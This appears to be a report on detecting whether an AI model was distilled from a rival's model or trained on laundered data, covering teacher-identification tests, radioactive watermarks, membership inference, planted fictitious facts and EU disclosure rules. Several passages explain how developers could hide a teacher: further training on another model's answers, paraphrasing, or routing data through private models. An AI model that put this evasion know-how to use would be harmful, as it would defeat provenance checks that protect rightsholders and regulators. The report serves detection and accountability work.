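A result of "none" from any of these tests means only that the tester found too little evidence against the candidates. A match can have an innocent explanation.

A student may pick up traces of a teacher from AI text on the public web, even if its developer never used that teacher. The experiment with 32 answers shows how little text can leave a trace, although on the web that text would be diluted by much other writing. To measure how often this causes false matches, researchers would need models with no contact with the teacher, and these are hard to find. Rawat and colleagues assume that most leading models may already have learned from one another, so they mostly used control models from competing American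 companies, whose legal terms discourage such distillation. Gemma 3 12B was one of these controls, and nobody outside Google can say whether its result comes from web text, undisclosed training on o1's outputs or something else.

Two models can also resemble each other because they have a common ancestor. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this resemblance to find models fine-tuned from a known base. In collections with more than 600 models, it found 80 to 90 percent of the descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of its matches were correct. In a test for distillation, the same resemblance could be mistaken for evidence that one model was trained on the other's outputs. The reference-based test largely avoids this error because the earlier checkpoint already resembles the ancestor. SCOUT's adjustment can't always prevent it, since Jang and colleagues prove that a correction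 calculated only from the candidates can't generally remove a similarity specific to one suspect and one candidate.

Identifying the teacher is hardest when the candidates learned from one another. Jang and colleagues tested seven models that had all learned from DeepSeek-R1. With ten candidates, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven. When the researchers added the other six R1 students to the candidates, it identified R1 for only one, while the reference-based test still identified R1 for six. An investigator who leaves related models out of the candidates gets a clear answer, but it could be wrong. If a company trains one model on Claude's answers and uses that model to train a second, the second may match Claude, the first model or neither.

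A student can also have several teachers. The developers of Dream-7B trained it on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and afterwards its grammar had moved towards both. SCOUT usually names only one candidate, and it names none when two are nearly tied, so a developer whose model learned equally from two rivals could look innocent. Rawat and colleagues also leave open which teacher their test would name if one model wrote the training data and another rewrote it. If a rival's model only grades the student's own answers, it may leave no style to detect.

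Later training can also hide the teacher, depending on the kind of training. Jang and colleagues examined 12 public models that other developers had built from R1's students, mostly through reinforcement learning. SCOUT had to choose one of ten candidate teachers for each model, and it identified R1 for all 12. But when the researchers continued training their own students on 800 answers from another teacher, SCOUT identified the new teacher in 33 of 36 cases after 15 percent of this second round, and in every case from 25 percent onwards. In a separate run with 1,000 answers, they removed the new teacher from the candidates at the end of training. SCOUT then identified the old teacher in six of 18 cases, the same rate as guessing.

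Hiding a teacher in this way doesn't have to make the student less accurate. When the new teacher was at least as strong as the old one, the students' median accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks rose by 14 percentage points. With a weaker teacher, it fell by 11 and 14 points. A developer could therefore distil a rival's model and then finish training the student on a few hundred answers from a strong model that it may lawfully use.

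Better software can't fully solve this problem. Jang and colleagues show that a test based on a model's outputs, when it has to choose between two equally likely training histories, can be right at most this often:

(1 + TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the outputs that the two histories produce. It is 0 if they produce the same outputs and 1 if their outputs never overlap. At 0, the best possible test is right half the time. The formula doesn't determine how close TV is to 0 for real histories, and even at 0, an investigator with older checkpoints or company records could tell the histories apart.

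### How often a flag is right

Even a fairly accurate test can implicate many innocent developers if few of the tested models are distilled. Suppose an investigator tests 40 models, four of which are distilled from a certain teacher. The test detects 80 percent of distilled models and has a false positive rate of 5 percent. On average, it flags 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 distilled models and 0.05 × 36 = 1.8 others, so only 3.2 of the 5 flags, or 64 percent, are correct.

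In general, the share of correct flags is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of distilled models, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. When distilled models are rare, f matters much more than d. In the example, raising detection to 100 percent increases the share of correct flags only to 69 percent, but lowering false positives to 1 percent increases it to 90 percent.

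The published tests have been tried on too few models to show precisely what share of flags would be right. With Rawat's results for unfamiliar teachers (13 of 19 detected and five of 19 falsely flagged), the investigator would flag about 2.7 guilty models and 9.5 innocent ones, so 22 percent of the flags would be right. If SCOUT's true false positive rate were 15 percent, which its clean results can't rule out, about 41 percent of its flags would be right, even with its detection rate of 18 in 19.

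Other evidence can improve these odds considerably. If a provider's logs identify a group of companies that collected its answers, and half of those companies trained on the answers, then 94 percent of flags from the 80 percent test are right. A passive test is therefore more useful for checking a suspicion than for searching every model on the market. Combining tests also helps, but less than it might seem. If two tests both rely on grammar, the same AI-generated text from the web could mislead both.

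### A teacher's name does not reveal its data

If the teacher's outputs are themselves the forbidden data, a reliable match is most of the proof, though an investigator would still have to rule out that the student learned from public copies of those outputs. If the forbidden data is a document, such as the freezer manual, even the best possible test could only link company B's model to company A's. The investigator would still need separate evidence that company A had trained on the manual.

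The tests detect a teacher's style, which can be the same whether or not the teacher was trained on a particular document. A Qwen model that has memorised the GPQA answers probably writes ordinary text much as it would without them. SCOUT already has trouble distinguishing R1 from its students.

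## Watermarks that carry over from teacher to student

A provider that expects rivals to train on its model's answers can watermark those answers in advance. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers can't notice it, but anyone with the secret key can test for it. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a student trained on marked text picks up a detectable trace of it. The key's owner then doesn't have to rely on similarities in style to detect that training.

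According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 marks the text it writes, even when customers use it through the API or another company's cloud, and Anthropic has been adding the mark to older models. Its stated reason is the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content.

### A secret key and a count of words

In one common method, software combines the secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as a "green list". It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly before it picks the next token. The list changes at every position because the preceding tokens change, so the text as a whole doesn't favour any particular word. Someone with the key can rebuild each list and count the green tokens. In unmarked text, about a quarter should be green.

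Suppose company A had marked its freezer guides, and one of them contains this sentence: "Check the door gasket first, because a swollen seal lets warm air reach the coils." To keep the arithmetic short, treat each word as one token and let each green list depend only on the word before. The first word has no predecessor, which leaves 14 words to score. Company A applies its key and finds eight green ones: gasket, first, because, swollen, seal, lets, warm and reach. Chance would produce 3.5 on average. The probability of getting eight or more by chance is

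p = Σ C(14, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁴⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.01, summed from k = 8 to 14

where C(14, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of 14. This is the p-value. One unmarked sentence in a hundred would look at least this green, so the sentence alone proves little. But if a longer passage had 80 green words out of 140, the same proportion, the p-value would be below one in a trillion.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When several words would fit, a model normally uses a random number to choose among them. The watermark instead derives that number from a key and the preceding words. If only one continuation is correct, there is no choice to mark, so code and factual passages carry less of the watermark. This makes it less useful against distillation, because much of what a rival might want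 from Claude is code.

### How the student acquires the bias

If "gasket" follows "door" unusually often in the training text because it was on the watermark's green list there, the student learns this bias along with the facts about freezers. It doesn't need the watermark key to do so. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, the student also doesn't need the same base model as the teacher, which it usually would need to pick up hidden traits from number lists.

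Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that watermarks carry over from teacher to student in language models. They had Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned Llama 1 on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. Checking the student's text for the watermark mostly fails, because green lists for different contexts are unrelated and the student acquires a bias only in contexts that appeared in its training. The researchers therefore ran watermarked text through the student and recorded its most likely token at each position.

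This test gave a p-value below 1 in 100,000 when 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was marked, even though the researchers used none of the student's training texts. When they could only read the student's answers, about 10 percent of the data had to be marked. When they had copies of the marked texts that the student had trained on, which a provider's logs might contain, 1 percent was enough in both cases.

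The test can also produce false positives. Its prompts contain marked text, so a model that repeats phrases from a prompt will seem to carry the watermark. Sander and colleagues exclude such repetitions. Without this exclusion, models that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the version of the test that reads only answers. A mistake in the tester's software could therefore produce what looks like overwhelming proof against an innocent developer.

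### Marked reasoning

Two years later, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, tested a newer watermark on the step-by-step reasoning that distillers value most. The key gives each candidate token a number R between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the software picks the token with the largest

R^(1/p)

where p is the probability the model gave that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token still appears with its original probability, but the chosen tokens tend to have a high R. TextSeal switches between two keys at random, because with only one the model would always give the same answer to the same question.

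The watermarked teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, solved mathematics problems, and a small Qwen model trained on 2,352 of its solutions. The student's score on GSM-8K rose from 64.5 to 79.9 percent. A student of the unmarked teacher scored 75.5 percent, so the watermark didn't spoil the training data. The watermark carried over to the student, with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. SynthID, the method behind Claude's watermark, also carried over to students.

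This is close to a best case. All the training text was watermarked, and the researchers had the exact texts and the student's predictions for each next token. A provider could be in a similar position if it kept good logs and the suspect published its weights.

### A test that needs only the suspect's answers

For testers who can only put questions to the suspect, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test that doesn't count tokens:

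1. The teacher answers a set of questions with its real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used in public.
2. The tester runs each set of answers through a small separate model, called the probe, and calculates the direction in which the probe's weights would move if it trained on them.
3. The tester does the same with the suspect's answers to other questions on the same subject.
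4. Software removes the directions that ordinary, undistilled models have in common, then measures how closely the rest of the suspect's direction matches each key's.

The p-value depends only on the rank of the real key:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 1,000

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students, using 24 models with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, they detected 79 percent of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 percent when it depended on three. The 2024 test detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Most of the students that Chang and colleagues missed had also failed to learn much mathematics from the teacher. Preparing the comparison takes about 450 hours on one graphics processor, but testing each further suspect takes less than two hours, so the method needs far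 less compute than training shadow models at frontier scale.

In the earlier example, where four of the 40 models were distilled, a test with a 45 percent detection rate and a 0.1 percent false positive rate would be correct about 98 percent of the time when it flagged a model.

However, the guarantee holds on average over all keys, and an owner normally has only one. At a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of innocent models, the median key flagged 4.3 percent and the worst key flagged 23 to 26 percent, depending on the version of the watermark. With 1,000 keys and so few innocent models, chance alone could raise the worst key's rate to only about 13.5 percent. Before relying on a match, a court or regulator should see how that key performs on models known to be innocent.

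The table shows how detection of the three-token watermark changed with other conditions, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The experiments used different groups of students, some with only 10 or 20 models, so small differences mean little.

| Condition | Students detected |
|---|---|
| Standard test | 99% |
| At least 75% of the training texts marked | Over 90% |
| At most 10% of the training texts marked | About 1%, the same as chance |
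| Another model lightly reworded the teacher's reasoning before training | 70% |
| Another model reworded it more thoroughly | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning after distillation | 93–100% |
| Further fine-tuning on unmarked code and science | 1% |
| Students of mathematics, tested on mathematics with new instructions | 83% |
| The same students, tested on code | 4% |
| The same students, tested on general conversation | 1% |

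A negative result therefore doesn't clear a developer. The student may have learned from the teacher in a subject nobody tested, or later training may have changed how it writes. Access to the weights wouldn't completely solve this either. When Chang and colleagues used the students' exact training texts, the older test still detected at least 95 percent of the further fine-tuned students at this setting, but its detection rate fell sharply on new text. They note that the high figure shows the students still retained those texts, not that the watermark itself had survived.

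### Marks in the weights and in the scores

All the watermarks described so far depend on the software that picks each token, and someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without that software. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) put the mark into the weights instead. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They trained three secretly chosen experts to favour a fixed green list. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, finds the positions where those experts were active, and checks whether green tokens follow more often than the unmarked version of the model would predict.

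The mark also passed to a student with no experts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 40,000 passages from a marked teacher. The test flagged 79.2 percent of the student's texts when the teacher was OLMoE and 81.1 percent when it was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 percent when the teachers were unmarked. These are shares of texts, whereas the 79 percent in *Watermark Basins* is a share of models. An owner who collected 100 texts from a suspect model would expect about 80 flags if it had been trained on the marked teacher's output, and one or two if it hadn't.

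It isn't clear how long the mark would last in a student, because te Lintelo and colleagues tested its durability only on the marked models. After 1,000 steps of further fine-tuning, they detected the mark in 60.4 percent of OLMoE's texts and 65.5 percent of DeepSeek's. After another model paraphrased the texts, they detected it in 34.9 and 57.0 percent.

A mark in a teacher's weights can also pass to a student through logit distillation. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that a Llama 2 student inherited much of the mark from a teacher of the same size and design, but the experiment did not include smaller students.

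*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a watermark that passes to a student model through scores alone, so it could work when a rival's model only grades the student's answers, as Claude allegedly did for DeepSeek. The provider would have to build this mark into its grading, because a score leaves almost no choice of words in which to place an ordinary text watermark. The mark appears in the form of the student's answers and in how the student solves problems. It remains detectable after further training, though deliberate removal weakens it more than further training does.

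### Who could use a watermark as evidence

A watermark helps an owner only if the owner applied it before anyone collected the text. Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026. The campaigns it gave dates for the following month had all ended by July. Unless the accused companies kept collecting text after the marking began, a watermark test probably couldn't support Anthropic's accusations about those campaigns.

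Claude's mark also does not identify a user or an account, so even a convincing match would not show whether the developer collected the text through fraudulent accounts, bought conversations from a reseller or found them on the web. Anthropic would still need its logs to establish that. A detectable trace offers a clue, because a few posts among trillions of words are less likely to leave one than a fine-tuning set made mostly of Claude's answers.

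The accused developer can't check the result of a watermark test without the key, but if the teacher model's owner reveals the key, anyone can search for the mark and remove it through further training, or produce text that falsely appears to come from the owner's model. An independent laboratory or regulator could hold the key in escrow and run the test for both sides.

The watermark's owner should deposit the key before the dispute begins. In a comparison of 1,000 keys, one always ranks first, even for a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs, so an owner who could choose the "real" key afterwards could accuse anyone. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the key in advance would prevent this without revealing the key.

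An independent tester who had the key would still need the owner's help, because the test in *Watermark Basins* requires the teacher to answer questions under hundreds of decoy keys. Anthropic has given eligible regulators, researchers and other organisations access to a watermark detector in private preview. The detector checks whether a piece of text carries the mark, which is not enough to run these tests on a model.

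The owner also has a stake in the result. It may choose the subject, the questions and the suspects, and it can leave tests that found nothing unreported. The accused developer should at least be able to see how many tests the owner ran and have someone else repeat the test behind the accusation. The research would also benefit from independent replication, because many of the researchers who worked on the 2024 test, TextSeal and *Watermark Basins* are employed by Meta, which develops models itself.

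None of this helps against a developer that launders data through its own private teacher. The developer has no reason to mark the teacher's outputs, and if it did, only it would hold the key. Company A likewise gains nothing by making its freezer guides traceable. The publisher could test for a watermark in company B's model only if it had put its own mark in the manual before selling it.

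## Whether the original documents can be traced in the student

Even without a mark in the manual, the publisher can try a membership test, which checks whether company B's model predicts the manual's text better than similar text it can't have seen. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so better tests also compare the model with reference models trained on similar data without the manual. Researchers usually grade a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training document higher than a random unseen one. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

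If a document reached the student only through a teacher or synthetic text, the student could still retain some of its wording, a fact found only in that document, or a general skill the document helped teach. Only the wording or the fact could identify the document.

### Membership tests on students

Several research groups had proposed distillation as a way to protect private data, since the student never touches the data itself. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that this protection is limited. They trained small image classifiers on photos and distilled them into students using different photos. They also trained many teachers with and without a given photo to learn how it changed a teacher's predictions on other images. For one photo of a red parrot, predictions on ten other images revealed whether the teacher had trained on it with 73 percent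 accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the teacher's bird scores for them.

There is a limit to what can leak this way. If the student learns about a document only through the teacher's outputs, then

I(document; student) ≤ I(document; outputs) ≤ I(document; teacher)

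where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A page that left no trace in the teacher can't leave one in the student. The limit applies to the best possible test, though, and a particular test may work better on the student. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared 12 teacher–student pairs and found that the teachers protected their training data better.

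In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) came close to testing laundering in language models. They split 11,000 instructions with answers in half, trained teachers on one half and used the other to distil students. The best membership test on a student reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with up to 0.98 on a teacher.

A publisher asking about one document needs a test that rarely flags documents that weren't used in training. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the tests on students from one model family flagged an average of only about 1.8 percent of the documents their teacher had trained on. The best tests on the teachers themselves flagged 62 to 71 percent.

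A publisher with a large archive could learn more from such a weak signal by combining it across many articles. If the teacher had trained on 10,000 of its articles, the publisher would expect about 184 flags instead of 100, far more than chance would explain if the articles are independent and the comparison articles are similar to them. This would be evidence about the archive as a whole, but not about any single article.

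Even these results probably overstate what the publisher of the freezer manual could find. The teachers had learned their small private collections so thoroughly that the simplest test had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.97 when run on the teachers, and one manual among trillions of words would leave a much fainter trace.

A newer test gets far better results, under conditions that suit it. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied students that write their own answers while a teacher supplies next-token probabilities. The teacher also sees a reference answer that the student never sees. Measuring how well the student predicts that reference answer reveals almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.56. Lu and colleagues instead have the student write eight new answers and calculate, for every token,

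d = log p(student) − highest log p among the reference models

A positive d means that the student assigns the token a higher probability than any of eight models trained the same way without that record. In one mathematics experiment, only 7 percent of tokens had a positive d. The test gives positive values full weight and negative values little weight. Across 15 students, its average AUC was 0.875, and at a false positive rate of 1 percent it detected 21 to 74 percent of the records. The detection rate was 8 to 41 percent for a version that needs only text.

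So a document's use may be detectable even if the document was hidden from the student. However, the students had trained on the questions that belonged to the hidden answers, and the test may partly detect those questions. Company B's model never trained on any part of the manual. The tester also needs the teacher, the student's base model and the training settings, and the publisher has none of these.

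### What synthetic text reveals about its source

Anyone can download company A's guides, so the publisher could test the guides instead of a model. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Canary's Echo* with canaries, which are records that researchers plant in training data and later try to detect. They fine-tuned a model on film reviews or news articles, with each canary repeated 12 times, and had it write a synthetic collection of the same size. The tester saw only the synthetic text.

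The most successful test simply counts pairs of neighbouring words. It estimates how probable word w is after word v as

P(w | v) = (count of "v w" + 1) / (count of v + V)

where V is the number of different words. The tester multiplies these probabilities along the canary and divides the result by the average for reference models. When the canaries were ordinary reviews or articles, the AUC was 0.74 for reviews and 0.68 for news. A tester who could query the generator itself reached 0.91 and 0.99. In a further comparison, a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times more often to be as detectable in the synthetic text as in the generator.

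The synthetic text contained almost no copying. In one experiment with 50-word canaries, the synthetic reviews contained an average of 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences when the generator had trained on that canary, and 4.1 when it had not. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 in both cases. The search for shared 13-word sequences that OpenAI used for GPT-3 would have found nothing.

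Strange canaries, such as random-looking strings, were easiest to detect in the generator but nearly impossible to detect in its synthetic text. A model asked for a film review is unlikely to write a random string, even if it has memorised one. Canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending were easier to detect in the synthetic text. For reviews, 30 ordinary words at the start raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.76.

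These tests resemble an internal audit more than anything the publisher could do. Meeus and colleagues trained their reference models on the same private data as the generator, apart from the canaries. To do the same, the publisher would need the rest of company A's training files.

### Wording fades and skill remains

A student can recite a long passage only if it has learned almost every word in order. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's ability to recite passes to its student. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web passages and distilled it into a model with 1.4 billion. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced exactly the next 50.

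The teacher had memorised 0.33 percent of the passages and the student 0.07 percent. A small model trained on the passages without a teacher had memorised 0.17 percent. The student had memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but this small model had not. A student trained on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities had memorised 50 of them.

The experiment made memorisation easier than laundering would, because the first student trained on the same passages as the teacher, and the second trained on text that began with the first 50 tokens of those passages. When the researchers removed the 706 passages that the student had memorised and distilled again from the same teacher, the number of memorised passages fell to four.

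Borkar and colleagues attribute the fading to the training goal. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the exact next word a high probability even when nothing in the context makes it predictable. Distillation lets the small model's predictions stay uncertain where it can't match the teacher. The surviving passages are mostly simple and repetitive, and the teacher and the ordinary small model both memorised the same 676 of the 706. Standard warnings and part lists might survive in company B's model, but they would be weak evidence because many manuals share them.

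The original wording sometimes survives in the student. Borkar and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dankers and Raunak in which students trained on a teacher's translations usually inherited text the teacher had memorised. If company A's guides quoted a whole paragraph of the manual, company B's model could memorise that paragraph like any other training text.

General skill passes from teacher to student much more easily than memorised passages do. In the same experiment with OLMo-2 models, the student's skill in predicting new text closed almost nine tenths of the gap between the ordinary small model and the teacher. Yet the student had memorised only 0.09 percent of the passages, compared with the teacher's 8.90 percent.

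Skill at diagnosing faults may be most of what company B gains, but an investigator can't trace it to the manual. A model can learn from hundreds of manuals to check the simple causes of a fault before the expensive ones. Company B's model would probably diagnose faults about as well if company A had never used this particular manual, so good diagnoses are not evidence that it did.

### Facts found in only one source

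A fact can survive a complete change of wording, and anyone who rewrites a manual to train a repair model will want to keep its facts. A fact that appears in only one source can therefore serve as a marker of that source.

Cui, Wei and colleagues tested markers of this kind in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025). They invented a dish called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They had a language model write 1,000 different documents about it and mixed these into 100 million tokens of further training for a model with 7 billion weights. After they fine-tuned the model on unrelated trivia questions, it still gave the right details 76.5 percent of the time when asked about the pie.

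To make sure that the model wasn't just guessing plausible ingredients, they compared the true statement with 1,000 versions that had other countries and ingredients:

z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the alternatives) / standard deviation

Loss is low when the model assigns a statement high probability, so a strongly negative z means the model favours the planted version. A z of −1.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. The model's z was −5.4 before the trivia training and −4.6 after it.

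In Cui and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote varied texts about a fact and another learned the fact from them. This resembles the second half of distillation, though they didn't test distillation itself. The first half is less certain, because Company A's model has to pick up the fact from the manual and then include it in the guides. That is easier if the manual is in its prompt.

Detection also depends on how often the material is repeated. In small models trained from scratch, the marker became reliable at about 256 documents, less than 0.1 percent of the training data. The manual may state a fact only once, but if company A's model repeats it in one of every 500 guides, company B's model will train on it 400 times. Laundering could therefore make a fact easier to detect than training on the manual alone would.

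Some markers arise by accident. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that came from scans of two 1950s papers, when software joined words from neighbouring columns. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025), Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Comparing the models helped the researchers narrow down when the phrase entered the training data, and they identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

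But the phrase also appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Since the phrase has more than one origin, finding it in a model doesn't prove that the model learned from the badly scanned papers.

### A false fact in the freezer manual

The door gasket fact is true, so a technician could have found it independently. Suppose the publisher therefore adds a harmless false note to the manual before selling it. According to the note, technicians call the bracket under the drain pan a "Pellworth clip", after a fitter in Hull who made the first one out of brass for a fishmonger. The publisher picks the town, the material and the type of customer at random, each from a list of 20, and leaves a dated record with a lawyer. The note is about freezers, so company A's model has some reason to repeat it.

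Later, the publisher asks company B's model about the Pellworth clip, without mentioning any of the details and with web search turned off. The model answers that it comes from Hull, that the first one was brass and that the customer was a fishmonger. If nothing had carried the note to the model, the chance of matching all three details would be at most

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000

whatever the model tends to guess, because the publisher chose the details at random. The publisher then searches company A's public guides for "Pellworth" and finds the clip in 300 of them. The text search that failed on the reworded manual works again, because an invented name has no synonym.

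This is strong evidence that information from the note reached company B's model, most likely through the guides. The evidence doesn't show that company B had the manual or knew about it, or that its model learned anything else from the manual. It also doesn't show whether company A trained on the manual, put it in a prompt or found the note on someone else's website.

The note could also have reached company B's model innocently:

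| Innocent route | What the publisher could check |
|---|---|
| A technician repeated the note on a forum, and a web crawler collected it | Web archives from before company B trained its model |
| Another author believed the note and printed it in a lawful guide | Later books and articles about freezers |
| The publisher revealed it in a free sample or advertisement | Its own releases |
| The model looked it up while answering | Whether it still knows the answer offline |
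| Company B trained on conversations in which the publisher had asked about the clip and given the details | Dates and wording of earlier tests |
| Someone with permission to train on the manual released a dataset | The publisher's own licences |

False facts do spread in these ways. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin disease called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies about it. According to Futurism, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing it as real within weeks, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies. An invented place can even become real, as happened with Agloe, a fictitious hamlet that mapmakers put on a map of New York State in the 1920s to catch copiers. A nearby fishing lodge later took the name.

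These routes matter more than lucky guesses. Suppose that laundering would make the model give all three details 40 percent of the time, and that there is a 1 percent chance that the note reached it innocently. The correct answer is then about

0.40 / (0.01 + 1/8,000) ≈ 40

times as likely with laundering as without it. If guessing were the only alternative, the ratio would be 3,200. Adding a fourth detail would hardly change the 40, but a thorough search for public copies of the note could raise it considerably.

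The publisher could also give each customer a different version. If only company A's copy contained "Hull", a technician with another copy couldn't have been the source, though someone might still have leaked company A's copy. Older versions of company B's model could help too. If the last version from before the guides came out can't answer questions about the clip and the next one can, the guides become a more likely source.

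Failing to find the clip would prove little, since company A's model may not have learned the note or may have had no reason to write it. Even finding it may not be enough in court. Fred Worth, the author of a 1974 trivia book, made up the first name "Philip" for the television detective Columbo to catch anyone who copied him. The name appeared in the board game Trivial Pursuit, and Worth sued its makers for copyright infringement and lost. Copyright generally leaves information free to use, so the publisher would have a stronger case against company A, which was bound by the manual's licence.

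Company A could try to remove such markers by deleting every claim it can't confirm in a second source. That would remove the Pellworth clip, but also the line about the door gasket, which no other publication mentions.

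## What current disclosure rules ask about teachers and synthetic data

In the freezer example, the publisher can search company A's guides only because it already knows they exist. If company B had to publish which datasets and models its model had learned from, the publisher would know where to look. The EU and California both require developers to publish something about their training data, and both rules mention synthetic data. To compare how far back the rules reach, this section counts the teacher as one step back from the student and the teacher's own training data as two.

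### The EU template

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of what it trained the model on, even if it releases the model under an open licence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, the amount typically used to train a model with about a billion weights.

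Providers must summarize their training content using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must publish the summary by the day a model goes on the EU market, or by 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office may check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider trained on a particular work.

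Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data that the provider created, or had someone create, to train the model "directly on the outputs of another AI model", including through distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. A provider would therefore have to report a rival's model even if it only graded the student's answers, as Claude allegedly did for DeepSeek. The section doesn't cover using a model to clean or enrich data. Zhipu allegedly had Claude do both grading and cleaning, and only the grading would belong in this section.

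If the teacher is on the market, the provider must name it and link to the teacher's own summary if it has one. If the teacher isn't on the market, the provider must give some information about it, including a general description of its training data. Of the current rules, this requirement comes closest to addressing data laundering, and the Commission says one of its reasons is to prevent "circumvention of the disclosure obligations" elsewhere in the form. However, the provider has to describe the teacher's data only "if known", and only in as much detail as people need to exercise their rights and the Commission needs to prevent circumvention.

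Section 2.5 also leaves out synthetic data that the provider found or bought. Public datasets go in section 2.1, where the provider must name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type used in training. Suppose company A's 200,000 guides average 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total, and company B's model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. The guides would make up 0.01 percent of that text, so company B could describe them with a phrase like "technical text, some of it synthetic" and would not have to mention company A's model.

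Providers have to disclose even less about datasets licensed by rightsholders. They only have to confirm that they have such licences and tick the type of content. The Midjourney pictures that Adobe licensed from its contributors seem to fall into this category, so the form would not require Adobe to say that a model made them.

If company B had fine-tuned another company's model instead of its own, it might not owe a summary at all. A company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For many language models, training takes roughly

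C ≈ 6PD

operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. P is the same for the original model and the fine-tuned one, so the comparison comes down to tokens. If the original model trained on a trillion tokens, company B would have to fine-tune on more than 333 billion, which means going through the guides over 3,300 times. Even then, its summary would cover only the fine-tuning data and name the original model.

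### The form filled in for an invented model

Suppose company C sells a model called Tern in the EU. It trained Tern from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, including three sources that matter here:

- **Answers from Heron**, a rival's model that anyone can pay to use.
- **Text from Tern-Max**, an in-house model that company C never released. Tern-Max trained on web pages and a folder of technical manuals, including the freezer manual.
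- **A dataset bought from a broker**, consisting of people's conversations with another company's chatbot, Egret. A reseller of access to Egret saved the conversations and sold them to the broker.

Company C could honestly fill in the relevant parts of the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) as follows:

| Part of the form | Company C's answer | What the answer leaves out |
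|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Model dependencies | "None" | Both teachers, because this field covers only modified models |
| 1.3 Amount of text | "More than 10 trillion tokens" | How much of the text is synthetic |
| 2.2.2 Private datasets from third parties | "Conversations between people and a chatbot, in English and German, with some personal data" | Egret, the reseller and the broker |
| 2.5 Generators on the market | "Heron", with a link to its summary | The number of answers, the subjects, and whether Heron's terms allowed this use |
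| 2.5 Other generators | "Tern-Max, an internal model trained on web text and technical literature" | The freezer manual |

To find out what Heron learned from, a reader can follow the link to Heron's summary, which should name the models that generated its synthetic data. In principle, the reader can repeat this for each earlier teacher until reaching one without a summary. If Heron came out before August 2025, its provider may not have to publish a summary until August 2027.

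The form calls for a description of Tern-Max's training data, which is two steps back from Tern, but only in general terms. The Commission does not require providers to list individual works, so "technical literature" may well be enough. Company C could also put another private model between the manual and Tern-Max, training only the extra model on the manual and then training Tern-Max on that model's output. It might then describe Tern-Max's data as "web text and synthetic technical text". A regulator could object that this is the kind of circumvention the form is meant to prevent, but the form doesn't specify how many private models back the description must go.

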